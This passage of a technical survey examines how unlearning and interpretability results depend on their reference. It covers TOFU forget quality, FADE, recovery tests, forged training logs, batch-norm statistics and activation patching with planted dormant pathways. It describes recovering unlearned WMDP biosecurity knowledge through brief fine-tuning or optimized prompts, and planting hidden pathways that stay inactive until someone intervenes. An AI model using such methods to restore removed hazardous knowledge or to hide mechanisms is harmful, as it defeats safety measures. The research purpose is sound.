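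Maini and colleagues decided against comparing the raw probabilities of the true answers, since two retain-only models with different random seeds can assign different probabilities. They used a paraphrase because fine-tuning may inflate the probability of the exact wording it trained on. None of the four simple unlearning methods they tried passed this test when removing 2 authors, since every p-value stayed below 0.05. With more authors to remove, the models that reached a high forget quality had become useless for other purposes.

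The truth ratio can also be used without a retain-only reference. *KUDA* (2026) uses the same benchmark but aims for a ratio close to 1, where the model can't distinguish true answers from false ones. This target matches the retain-only reference only if a model that never trained on an author gives true and false answers about the same probability. That seems unlikely to hold for every question, because a name, a birthplace or the popularity of a genre could make one answer more probable than another.

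Cho and colleagues found that forget quality depends heavily on which wording of the true answer the tester uses. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TOFU, then used gradient ascent to remove 1 percent of the data (the forget set). Gradient ascent raises the loss on that data instead of lowering it. They report forget quality as the base-10 logarithm of a p-value, so the best possible score is 0.

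| Model | Wording of the true answer | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | Paraphrase | −20.73 |
| After unlearning | Paraphrase | −5.03 |
| After unlearning | Original | −31.05 |

When the test uses the paraphrase, unlearning appears to have made a great deal of progress. Yet the unlearned model still reproduced answers from the forget set word for word, including the one about an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The paraphrase was meant to keep memorized wording from distorting the test, but in this case it hid the fact that the model could still reproduce that wording.

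The model still didn't pass. Its score of −5.03 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00001, so even the paraphrased version of the test easily distinguishes the model from a retain-only one. The improvement from −20.73 is not a sign that the model forgot much of the material.

### Comparing everything the models might write

Adding more wordings would help, but there are endless ways to express a fact. Cho and colleagues therefore let the two models supply the answers. Their measure, FADE, draws 100 answers per question from each model and checks how likely the other model finds them. With M for the unlearned model and R for the retain-only model,

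FADE = average of log [R(x) / M(x)] over answers x from R + average of log [M(x) / R(x)] over answers x from M

This is the symmetric KL divergence between the two models' answers. It is zero if they answer identically and has no upper limit. The comparison uses the same reference model as TOFU's own test and differs only in the answers used.

We can compute the distance for the beekeeper by counting only two outcomes, the true answer and anything else. The original model gives the true answer a probability of 0.9 and the retain-only model gives it 0.2, which puts them 2.5 apart. Method B's distance from the retain-only model is 0. If method A leaves the true answer a probability of one in a thousand, its distance is 1.1, still less than the original's. But the distance grows as that probability falls further. Below about one in a million, A is further from the retain-only model than the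 original is, and at 0 the distance is infinite.

Cho and colleagues saw the same thing in practice. They tested five unlearning methods on TOFU, using the FADE between retain-only models with different seeds as a realistic best score. None came close. Two levelled off far from that score, and two others, gradient ascent and a variant that also trains on retained data, moved further away as unlearning went on. The fifth had nearly perfect forget quality and good general performance after removing 10 percent of the data, but its most likely answer to one question about a forgotten author was the word "the" over and over.

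That question asked what the author's father did for a living. Three retain-only models agreed on a sensible guess, "a respected dermatologist in Taipei", giving it probabilities of roughly 15, 41 and 18 percent. The highest probability any unlearned model gave this answer was about one in a billion.

For image generators, Cho and colleagues estimated the same quantity from how well each model removes noise from the other's pictures. The table shows their results for Van Gogh. The middle column gives the standard measure of success, which is the share of pictures that a separate classifier doesn't recognize as being in his style.

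| Model | Not recognized as Van Gogh | FADE |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 108.2 |
| Retain-only, another seed | 99% | 1.92 |
| EDiff | 98% | 327.8 |
| ESD | 100% | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 26% | 216.9 |
| SHS | 88% | 149.2 |

All four unlearning methods moved the generator away from the retain-only model, including the two that looked nearly perfect to the classifier.

This is strong evidence that these methods don't produce what retraining would have produced. It is weaker evidence that they fail to remove knowledge, because FADE gives a bad score both to a model that still knows the answer and to one that produces gibberish. Gibberish might satisfy someone removing hazardous knowledge, but it shouldn't satisfy a developer handling a deletion request, because it is easy to notice and the person who made the request didn't ask for a broken model.

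FADE also requires a retain-only model, which developers use unlearning to avoid training. Training one is acceptable for a benchmark, where the same model can be used to test many methods, but not in ordinary use. In *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024), Kristian Georgiev and colleagues proposed using data attribution to predict what a retrained model would output, then fine-tuning the original model to match those predictions. Developers can then approximate the retain-only model without training it, although any error in the attribution becomes an error in the fine-tuning target.

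### Recovery tests and the never-trained control

A model can stop giving an answer while keeping the information that produces it. Researchers test for this hidden knowledge by training the unlearned model a little more on related data, or by searching for prompts that bring the answers back. These recovery tests can make unlearning look ineffective. In one earlier test, an unlearned model answered 29.9 percent of the biosecurity questions in WMDP correctly. After brief further training on other material, it answered 62.4 percent correctly, close to the original model's 64.4 percent.

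Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that a test of this kind may teach the model the answers. If it does, a model that had forgotten the material would look as though it hadn't. To check for this, one has to run the same test on a control model that never had the knowledge. Suppose the unlearned model's score rises from 30 to 60 percent. The table shows two possible results for the control.

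| Control's accuracy before | Control's accuracy after | Gain left to explain in the unlearned model |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 25 points |
| 30% | 58% | 2 points |

In the first row, most of the gain probably comes from knowledge that survived unlearning. In the second, nearly all of it comes from the test itself. The unlearned model's scores are the same in both rows, so we need the control to tell the two cases apart.

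Feng and colleagues ran such a control with Phi-1.5, a small language model released before TOFU existed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictitious authors, trained Phi-1.5 on some of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy rose significantly, although the training questions contained no facts about the people in the test questions. Phi-1.5 can't have been recovering anything, so the questions must share patterns that help with answering new ones.

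Prompts can carry information too. Feng and colleagues estimate that the 100-token prompts in one earlier study could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 bits needed to spell out the answers that the model got right. There was room for those answers, but the earlier researchers had optimized the prompts on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how all the answers could have got in. More persuasively, Feng and colleagues trained one model on the WMDP biosecurity questions until it overfitted, then used it to construct a prompt that raised the accuracy of a model without that training from 39.9 to 53.8 percent. A prompt can therefore bring in outside knowledge, though it is unclear how much this affected earlier tests.

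The apparent recovery also depended on how the tester read the answer. With one such prompt, an unlearned model scored 53.9 percent when Feng and colleagues took the option letter it rated most likely as its answer, but only 26.3 percent, still close to guessing, when they checked the answers it wrote out.

*OpenUnlearning* (2025) includes comparison with a retain-only model, as the control, in its evaluation standards. Its relearning test measures whether the score for forgotten knowledge rises faster in the unlearned model than in a model learning the material for the first time.

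Even a good control can mislead if unlearning has damaged the model. A model that produces gibberish may learn more slowly than an undamaged one, so slow relearning could reflect damage rather than forgetting. A control is also hard to get for real-world knowledge. A model has no information about fictitious authors unless it was trained on them, but almost every large language model has been trained on some virology. A proper control for a biosecurity test would be a model pretrained on filtered data but otherwise as similar as possible to the unlearned model.

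### How firm is the retain-only standard?

As in data attribution, the random seed matters, but how much it matters depends on what is compared. For the question about the author's father, one retain-only model gave the answer "a dietitian" a probability of about 3 percent, and another gave it less than 0.003 percent. Cho and colleagues took their list from the answers that the first model rated most probable, which exaggerates the contrast. An unlearned model could match one of these models on this answer and differ from the other by a factor of a thousand. Over all the answers, the retain-only models were far closer to one another than to any unlearned model. Measuring the variation between seeds first, as Cho and colleagues did, shows how close an unlearned model can reasonably be expected to come to a retain-only model.

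Averages over the forget set can also hide differences between examples. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) tests unlearning with an attacker who receives a model and an example, and has to decide whether the model unlearned that example or never trained on it. If unlearning worked perfectly, the attacker could do no better than chance. Many papers use a weak attacker who applies one rule to every example, such as "a low loss means that the model once trained on it". But a model can have a low loss on an easy example it never trained on. Hayes and colleagues therefore built a separate reference for each example, from models that had unlearned it and models that had never trained on it.

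Against two leading unlearning methods, a common weak attacker was right less than 60 percent of the time, while the attacker with separate references was right more than 70 percent. Unlearning made some examples in the forget set harder to detect and others easier. With the same two methods, more than half of the examples that nobody had asked to remove became more exposed, which a test restricted to the forget set would miss.

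Redundant data are a problem here too, as they are for leave-one-out. If ten news sites reported the beekeeper's job, the retain-only model might also give the true answer a probability of 0.9, and leaving the original model untouched would count as perfect unlearning. Maini and colleagues expect deletion requests to come mostly from people who appear only a few times in the training data, and the problem is smaller for them.

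Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) raise a more basic objection in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. They show that training can lead to the same weights with or without the data in question. Each training step usually uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. The one-parameter model from the previous section predicts θ for everything, and its gradient on a value y is θ − y. A batch containing 1 and 5 therefore has the average gradient θ − 3, and so does a batch containing 2 and 4. If someone demands the removal of the 5, the developer can point out that training on 2 and 4 would have given the same model. By that argument, the current model already counts as unlearned without any change.

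Thudi and colleagues show that, for standard models and datasets, one training batch can be replaced with another that produces nearly the same update to the weights. They call this forging. A dishonest developer could keep the original model, replace every batch in its training log that contains the unwanted example with one that lacks it, and present the altered log as evidence of retraining. They conclude that inspecting the weights cannot prove unlearning, so an auditor has to verify the procedure that produced the model.

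*The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the data, a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery. A forgery has to match only one number in the one-parameter model, but millions in a large network. An honest developer is therefore unlikely to end up in this position by accident. The logical point still stands, and it applies to method B as well. B gives the true answer a probability of 0.2, just like the retain-only model, but developers could have reached that number by lowering that answer's probability until it matched, so the match alone doesn't show that the blog post has left no trace elsewhere in the model.

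Modern language models also train in stages, and the order of the stages affects the result. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) consider two models trained on the same datasets in different orders. They prove for a type of linear model that gradient ascent on the forget set makes the two drift apart exponentially. Gradient ascent has the same effect in the one-parameter model. If the loss on the unwanted value y is (θ − y)² and the step size is 0.1, each step increases the distance between θ and y by 20 percent, so the gap between two such models also grows by 20 percent. Two models that start at 3.0 and 3.1 are 3.8 apart after twenty steps, so at most one of them can be close to any single retrained model.

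They then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on four datasets, varying only the position of the forget set in the sequence. In the smallest Llama model, unlearning by gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of the unwanted responses by 7.9 when the forget set had come first but by only 0.2 when it had come last. The change in accuracy on school mathematics problems also varied by more than 20 percent between orders.

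One could give each model its own target by retraining it in the same order without the forget set. The proof wouldn't rule out matching that target, but the reference would then have to specify the training order as well as the retain set, and outsiders often don't know the order. The result also applies only to methods that use nothing but the forget set, and methods that also train on retained data have more information to use.

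In some image models, the comparison also depends on numbers that aren't weights. Batch normalization, a common component, rescales activations using a stored mean and variance collected from the data during training. A retain-only model has statistics from the retain set, whereas an unlearned model has whatever statistics its unlearning procedure left. In *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, Shen and Li (2026) recomputed these statistics from retained data for unlearned models that other researchers had released, without changing any weights. In 47 of the 221 models tested this way, accuracy on the forget set rose by more than 1.2 percentage points, the typical variation between seeds in the main collection.

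One of the benchmarks passes a model if its accuracy on the forget set is within 5 points of its accuracy on unseen test data. The benchmark's reference is therefore a set of inputs rather than a second model. For one unlearned model, the gap was 4.1 points with the original statistics and 5.7 with the recomputed ones, so a shift of 1.6 points changed the verdict from pass to fail. Twelve published verdicts changed in this way, but only two of the changes held up under all of Shen and Li's checks.

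The old statistics were probably out of date, because unlearning had changed the weights and the stored means and variances no longer fitted them. Leftover traces of the removed data are a less likely explanation. When Shen and Li included removed images in recomputing the statistics, accuracy on the forget set changed by less than 0.1 points on average.

Shen and Li also describe concurrent work by Aaryaman Kalani and colleagues, *The Batch-Norm Illusion* (2026), in which the same operation changed forget accuracy by up to 78 points in models the researchers had trained themselves. Among the released models, Shen and Li saw similarly large changes only in ones that had already failed their benchmark's criterion. Of 19 unlearning papers that compared such networks with a retrained model, only four mentioned the statistics. Large language models don't have this problem because they use other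 kinds of normalization, which store no such statistics.

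## Whether unnatural activations give false answers

Many references used inside networks put the model in a state that no ordinary input produces. Zero activations, fitted constants and noisy embeddings obviously do this, and even an activation copied from a real prompt can, as in the spoofing examples. Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise had disrupted one attention head, but left open whether unnatural activations generally give misleading results.

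Patching a component can change a model's answer as researchers predicted even if the model doesn't ordinarily use the component in the way they thought. The patch may have worked through a part of the network that never operates on ordinary inputs. The change could then mislead researchers, who would normally take it as evidence for their explanation. Some reply that the response to an unnatural activation is still a fact about the network, and that later layers often ignore the unnatural part.

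### How patching leaves the natural range

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily patching creates unnatural activations. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and for every input of some class the pair lies within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the circle, but copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle.

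An unnatural activation can combine numbers that are each ordinary on their own, like a census record that lists a man as both never married and a husband. If the region of natural activations is convex (it has no dents or gaps), only a box with sides parallel to the axes always avoids this problem, because every value of one number can then occur with every value of the others.

They then measured how far three common methods move activations in Llama models:

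- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations for two kinds of input.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features, and the rewritten version replaces the original.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses training to find a direction in the space of activations that carries some variable, then swaps only the part of the activation along that direction.

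All three methods produced activations that differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. Grant and colleagues don't conclude that findings from these methods are wrong, because that depends on how the divergence affects later layers.

### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a divergence harmless if it doesn't affect the computation that follows. For example, if the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, replacing 3 and 2 with 10 and −5 changes nothing, even if no input ever produces 10 and −5. A patch that changes only a number's size is also harmless if later layers use only its sign.

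A pernicious divergence activates a pathway that natural inputs leave inactive. Their example is a network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three hidden units. Each unit computes a sum, and outputs it if it is positive and zero otherwise:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural activations. A researcher tries to change the answer from B to A by adding the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

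| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Patched B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch succeeds both times, but in one case the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which is inactive for every natural activation. A researcher who checked only the answers would miss this difference.

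When Grant and colleagues moved the patched activations back into the region spanned by natural A activations, the answer no longer changed to A. They take this to confirm that the divergence caused the effect. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the correction moves both patched activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A activations, and the network answers "B" for that average. Averages of natural activations can be unnatural, which is also a problem for mean ablation.

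A patch can also pass every test and still cause abnormal behavior in an untested context. Grant and colleagues extended the network with a third answer, C, and a separate context signal. The patch that activates unit 3 still gives A when this signal is weak, but it gives C when the signal is stronger, at levels normally too weak to produce C.

They stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. Suppose an engineer finds a direction that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. If she only wants more refusals, it may not matter which pathway produces them, but if she says that the model normally uses this direction to decide when to refuse, a hidden pathway would make that claim false. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes the same distinction, noting that an intervention can change behaviour without recovering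 the model's natural computation.

As a precaution, researchers can train DAS with a penalty for moving activations away from natural ones that have the same value of the variable. In a Llama model, a small penalty reduced divergence without making the patches less successful. But the penalty reduces both harmless and pernicious divergence, and Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling them apart.

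### The dispute over dormant pathways

Researchers had already argued about a case of this kind. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a small network that copies its input x to its output:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Here h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant. Only h₃ passes the input on to the output. Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. Patching h₃ gives activations of (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected.

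The researcher could instead patch along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally. Their sum is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, so the patch makes up the difference of 4 by adding 2 to each. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output, even though h₃ is still 1 and the change came through h₂, which is always zero in normal runs.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, when the model had to complete a sentence about John and Mary with the right name. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names, both in one MLP that seemed to contribute little to the task and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the patched model on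 average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without the part that the relevant later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that later weights ignore eliminated most of the patch's effect, even though that part shouldn't matter. Removing the corresponding part of the residual stream direction made little difference. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the MLP direction an illusion and the residual stream direction faithful. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so this is strong evidence that a patch can succeed without revealing something the MLP learned to do.

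They also connect this to editing facts. The edits Meng and colleagues made to GPT-2 XL are nearly equivalent to patches along a single direction, and such patches can work by activating a dormant pathway. That would explain why edits succeed even in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the small network, h₃ is the right direction, but only part of it lies along the output weights (0, 2, 1), and patching just that part gives 1.8 instead of 5. They argue that natural activations routinely vary in ways that have no effect through later weights, so a useful direction will often include such variation.

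The result depends on a detail of the test. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the remaining part of the direction to full length, while Wu and colleagues' calculation doesn't. Working out both versions for both directions gives these outputs:

| Direction | Whole direction | Relevant part, not rescaled | Relevant part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₃ | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ combined | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

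Without rescaling, the right direction does worse on the test than the dormant one, and with rescaling the test can't distinguish them. This network has only one output, so the relevant part of any direction points the same way. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where an MLP's output has 768 dimensions, but the small network shows that it isn't a reliable definition of an illusion.

Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so one that consistently halves the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer. In their experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably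 object that such a direction may do nothing more general than return the other fact's answer.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a real part of the model. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that a change of coordinates in the small network would make the dormant direction look like the meaningful one. In GPT-2, one could say the MLP contains two name-order signals that normally cancel, and that the patch separates them. They think this is unlikely, because strong signals that cancel almost exactly should be rare, and the same kind of direction appears even in a random MLP.

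### The distance between the two runs

A patch can also give a misleading score without activating any dormant pathway. In a patched run, one component carries information from one prompt while the rest of the model carries information from another. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the resulting score includes an interaction between the two.

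In the example of a day's pay, a worker with two hours at a wage of 3 earns 6, and her colleague with one hour at a wage of 1 earns 1. Giving the worker her colleague's hours lowers her pay from 6 to 3, an effect of 3. Giving the colleague the worker's hours raises his pay from 1 to 2, an effect of 1. The difference of 2 between these effects is the interaction, which equals the change in hours (1) times the change in wage (2).

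In a network, the interaction is at most

size of the change in the component × size of the change in everything that bypasses it × curvature of the later computation

It therefore tends to grow as the two runs become less alike, and it vanishes if the later computation is linear between them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads by patching in both directions. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the task with John and Mary, they correlated at 0.919 when the prompts swapped the names and at 0.509 when one prompt had three unrelated names.

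One head that copies the right name scored 2.58 when restored in a corrupted run but only 0.29 when corrupted in a clean run. Both numbers are correct, because the model's other heads largely make up for its loss in a clean run. Vaidyanathan and colleagues treat this interaction between heads as useful information about how components depend on one another, rather than an error to remove. But a researcher who uses two very different prompts and reports only one number can't tell how much of that number comes from the component alone.

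Compiled models, whose true circuits are known, may make patching look simpler than it is. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and every pair of inputs tested.

### Planting a pathway to see who finds it

In a real model, nobody knows which successful patches worked through the wrong mechanism. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet" and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that".

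Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, s − b)

where s measures how far the input to a later MLP extends in some fixed direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest s on any benchmark prompt. If the largest natural value is 3 and b is 3.1, the unit outputs 0 on every prompt, but a patch that pushes s to 4 makes it output 0.9. The planted pathways therefore leave the model's behaviour on the benchmark unchanged until somebody intervenes.

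Liu and Chen could switch these pathways off, so they counted a patch as a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the expected answer with the pathways on but not with them off. The pathways acted through new units in one version of the experiment, one existing neuron in another, and 64 existing neurons in a third. In a fourth version, they acted through 128 neurons that each stayed within its normal range, so that only the combination was unusual.

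They tested whether various scores could separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones across about 1.4 million interventions. The table gives the range of AUROCs they report across models and tasks. AUROC is the probability that a random wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Pathway visible in individual neurons | Pathway visible only in combinations |
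|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how natural activations vary | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' suggested test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after moving later activations towards natural ones | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

On the task with "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance in every model, with scores from 0.21 to 0.46. Distance from a flat surface fitted to nearby natural activations did equally badly. The patches that succeeded for the wrong reason were therefore usually closer to natural activations than those that succeeded for the right one. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push was often enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer through the normal mechanism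 took a larger push.

Among all interventions, including failed ones, distance did better than chance at identifying those in which a planted pathway supplied most of the preference for the answer. But researchers usually base their claims on successful patches.

This is a problem for software that uses distance as a warning. *reward-lens* flags patches with a large Mahalanobis distance, and labels them pernicious if their effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two answers' scores. It would not flag a patch that looks natural but works through a hidden pathway, and it could label an unusual patch pernicious even if the patch works through the normal mechanism.

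### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen propose examining the rest of the network instead of the patched activation. Their test has four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts, and record each later MLP neuron's normal range for each answer.
2. Run the patched model and note its answer.
3. Run the patched model again, forcing every later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer.
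4. Divide the resulting loss of preference for the answer by the model's typical preference on natural prompts.

Suppose a patched model favours "she" by 4 points, clamping reduces this to 1, and the typical natural preference is 3. The score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1, so abnormal activity contributed as much as a typical natural preference. A divergence that doesn't change the activity of later layers automatically scores zero.

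The test worked well in all four models when the planted pathway made individual neurons behave abnormally. This result partly follows from the experiment's design. If a planted unit is always zero on natural prompts, clamping it to its normal range switches it off, which is nearly how Liu and Chen defined a wrong-mechanism success.

The pathways that kept every neuron within its normal range are a fairer test of clamping, which scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on them in the three larger models. Moving later activations towards natural combinations before clamping raised most scores to between 0.73 and 0.85. But even with this change, the scores on "he" and "she" were only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so nobody yet has a dependable test for this kind of pathway.

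The planted models also provide evidence on the dispute between Makelov and Wu. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with visible pathways, it relied mainly on those pathways in 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the "he" and "she" task. A search that rewards only the right answer will use a shortcut if one is easier than the normal mechanism. In GPT-2, penalizing unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share of successes that relied mainly on the visible pathways from nearly all to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty didn't help when Liu and Chen prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS succeeded less often, but at least 92 percent of its remaining successes on that task still relied on the visible pathways.

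### What happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect but not how often such pathways occur naturally, so Liu and Chen also applied the clamping test to the same models without added pathways. They counted successes with a score above 1, meaning that abnormal activity contributed more than a typical natural preference. With ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and DAS, these made up at most 0.8 percent of successes in GPT-2 and the Pythia models. In Qwen, the only such cases were 2 of 808 DAS successes at one position.

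They then made the search harder by preventing DAS from using its usual direction and one or more of the directions in which activations vary most. When they excluded the usual direction and one high-variance direction in Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes scored above 1. DAS had apparently found more of the genuine signal in other directions, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' view of distributed representations.

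Qwen2.5-7B gave a different result. On the "is" and "are" task, about 30 percent of successes scored above 1, both with one direction excluded (49 of 154) and with four excluded (47 of 155). All of these came from patches at the final token. They involved normally active neurons that the patch had driven outside their usual range, rather than dormant units like those in the small network. In this case the patched activations also looked unusual, at 2.5 to 7 times the distance of ordinary patches at the same position.

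Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because nobody knows the true mechanism, and later layers may react to the clamping itself. The low rates elsewhere may also be underestimates. In models with planted pathways, a score above 1 detected 80 to 94 percent of the wrong-mechanism successes visible in individual neurons, but at most 2.6 percent of those visible only in combinations. The test also covered only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would miss a pathway through attention.

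A natural-looking reference can mislead. In the planted models, patches could stay close to ordinary activations and still produce the right answer through a pathway that ordinary inputs never use. Results from an unnatural reference may also be valid, since later layers may ignore whatever is odd about it. Researchers who want to claim that a patch reveals the model's normal mechanism therefore need to check its downstream effects, which they can currently do reliably only when the abnormal activity shows up in individual neurons.

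## When a change of reference reverses a finding

When researchers call a component necessary for a behaviour, they usually mean that ablating it stops the behaviour. Whether the behaviour stops can depend on what replaces the component's activation. Similarly, the score of the indirect object circuit depended on the ablation, and which of two unlearning methods did better depended on the comparison model. But many findings hold when the reference changes, and a simple calculation helps predict which ones.

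Suppose a component outputs 5 on hazardous prompts and 3 on ordinary ones, and the model warns if the output exceeds a threshold. Half the prompts are hazardous, so the mean output is 4. A researcher takes a hazardous prompt on which the model warns and replaces the component's output with zero, the mean, or its value on an ordinary prompt (a counterfactual input).

| Threshold | Zero (0) | Mean (4) | Counterfactual (3) |
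|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | Warning stops | Warning stops | Warning stops |
| 3.5 | Warning stops | Warning stays | Warning stops |
| 2 | Warning stops | Warning stays | Warning stays |

At a threshold of 4.5, all three experiments suggest that the component is necessary. At 3.5, mean ablation suggests that it isn't, and at 2, only zero ablation still suggests that it is. The component behaves identically in every row, and only the threshold that a later part of the model applies to it changes.

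### A constant part and a varying part

We can write the component's output on a prompt x as

a(x) = m + v(x)

where m is its average over all prompts and v(x) is the deviation from that average. Here m is 4, and v is +1 on hazardous prompts and −1 on ordinary ones. If x is the hazardous prompt and x′ the ordinary one, the three substitutes lower the value by different amounts:

- zero: m + v(x) = 5
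- mean: v(x) = 1
- counterfactual: v(x) − v(x′) = 2

The warning stops if this amount is at least as large as the margin, which is the distance between the original value and the threshold. The margins in the three rows are 0.5, 1.5 and 3. All three substitutes stop the warning at a margin of 0.5, all but the mean stop it at 1.5, and only zero stops it at 3. In general, the substitutes agree when the margin is smaller than all three amounts or larger than all three, and disagree when it lies in between.

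Zero and mean ablation differ by exactly m, the component's average output, so they give nearly the same result when m is close to zero. Mean ablation and counterfactual patching both leave m in place and test only the part of the output that varies. Li and Janson's results for GPT-2 small fit this pattern, since the ranking of components from mean ablation was much closer to the ranking from matched prompts than the one from zero ablation was.

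Replacing a component's output with zero can change behavior less than replacing it with the mean or a counterfactual value. If the component outputs 1 on hazardous prompts and −3 on ordinary ones, its mean is −1. With a warning threshold of −0.5, substituting either the mean or the counterfactual value of −3 stops the warning, but substituting zero leaves it on.

The mean also depends on the mix of prompts. In the original example, if a share p of the prompts is hazardous, the mean is 3 + 2p. At a threshold of 3.5, mean ablation stops the warning only if p is at most a quarter. Two researchers who study the same model with the same method can therefore reach opposite conclusions because one of them used a larger share of hazardous prompts.

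Rankings of components can reverse too. Suppose component A outputs 10.5 on hazardous prompts and 9.5 on ordinary ones, while B outputs 2 and −2, and the model adds them up. On a hazardous prompt, zero ablation lowers the sum by 10.5 for A and by 2 for B, so A looks about five times as important. Mean ablation lowers it by 0.5 for A and by 2 for B, so B looks four times as important. A supplies most of the sum on a hazardous prompt, but most of the difference in the sum between hazardous and ordinary prompts comes from B.

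Testing only hazardous prompts causes some of the disagreement in the table. At a threshold of 3.5, mean ablation leaves the warning on for both hazardous and ordinary prompts, so the model can no longer tell them apart and its accuracy over both kinds falls from 100 to 50 percent. Zero ablation also reduces accuracy to 50 percent, by stopping every warning, and swapping the values reduces it to 0. When both kinds of prompt are tested, all three interventions show that the model needs the component to recognize hazardous prompts.

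At a threshold of 2, the intact model warns on every prompt and is right half the time. Replacing the component's output with a mean or counterfactual value changes nothing, while zero ablation stops all warnings and leaves accuracy at one half. The model needs the component to warn, but the component doesn't help it recognize a hazard. Anyone who claims that a component is necessary should therefore specify whether the model needs it to produce the output at all or to produce it on the right prompts.

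### Patching and ablation measure different things

The theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, that neither the effect of patching a component nor the effect of ablating it limits the other, follows from two formulas. In the paper's simplified model, each component adds a contribution to a running total, and the sign of a score computed from that total decides the answer. If αᵢ(x) is component i's output on prompt x, and βᵢ is the weight that the score gives it, then

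change in score from patching i = βᵢ × (αᵢ(x′) − αᵢ(x))

change in score from ablating i = −βᵢ × αᵢ(x)

Here x′ is the prompt that supplies the patch, and ablation means deletion, which is the same as setting the output to zero.

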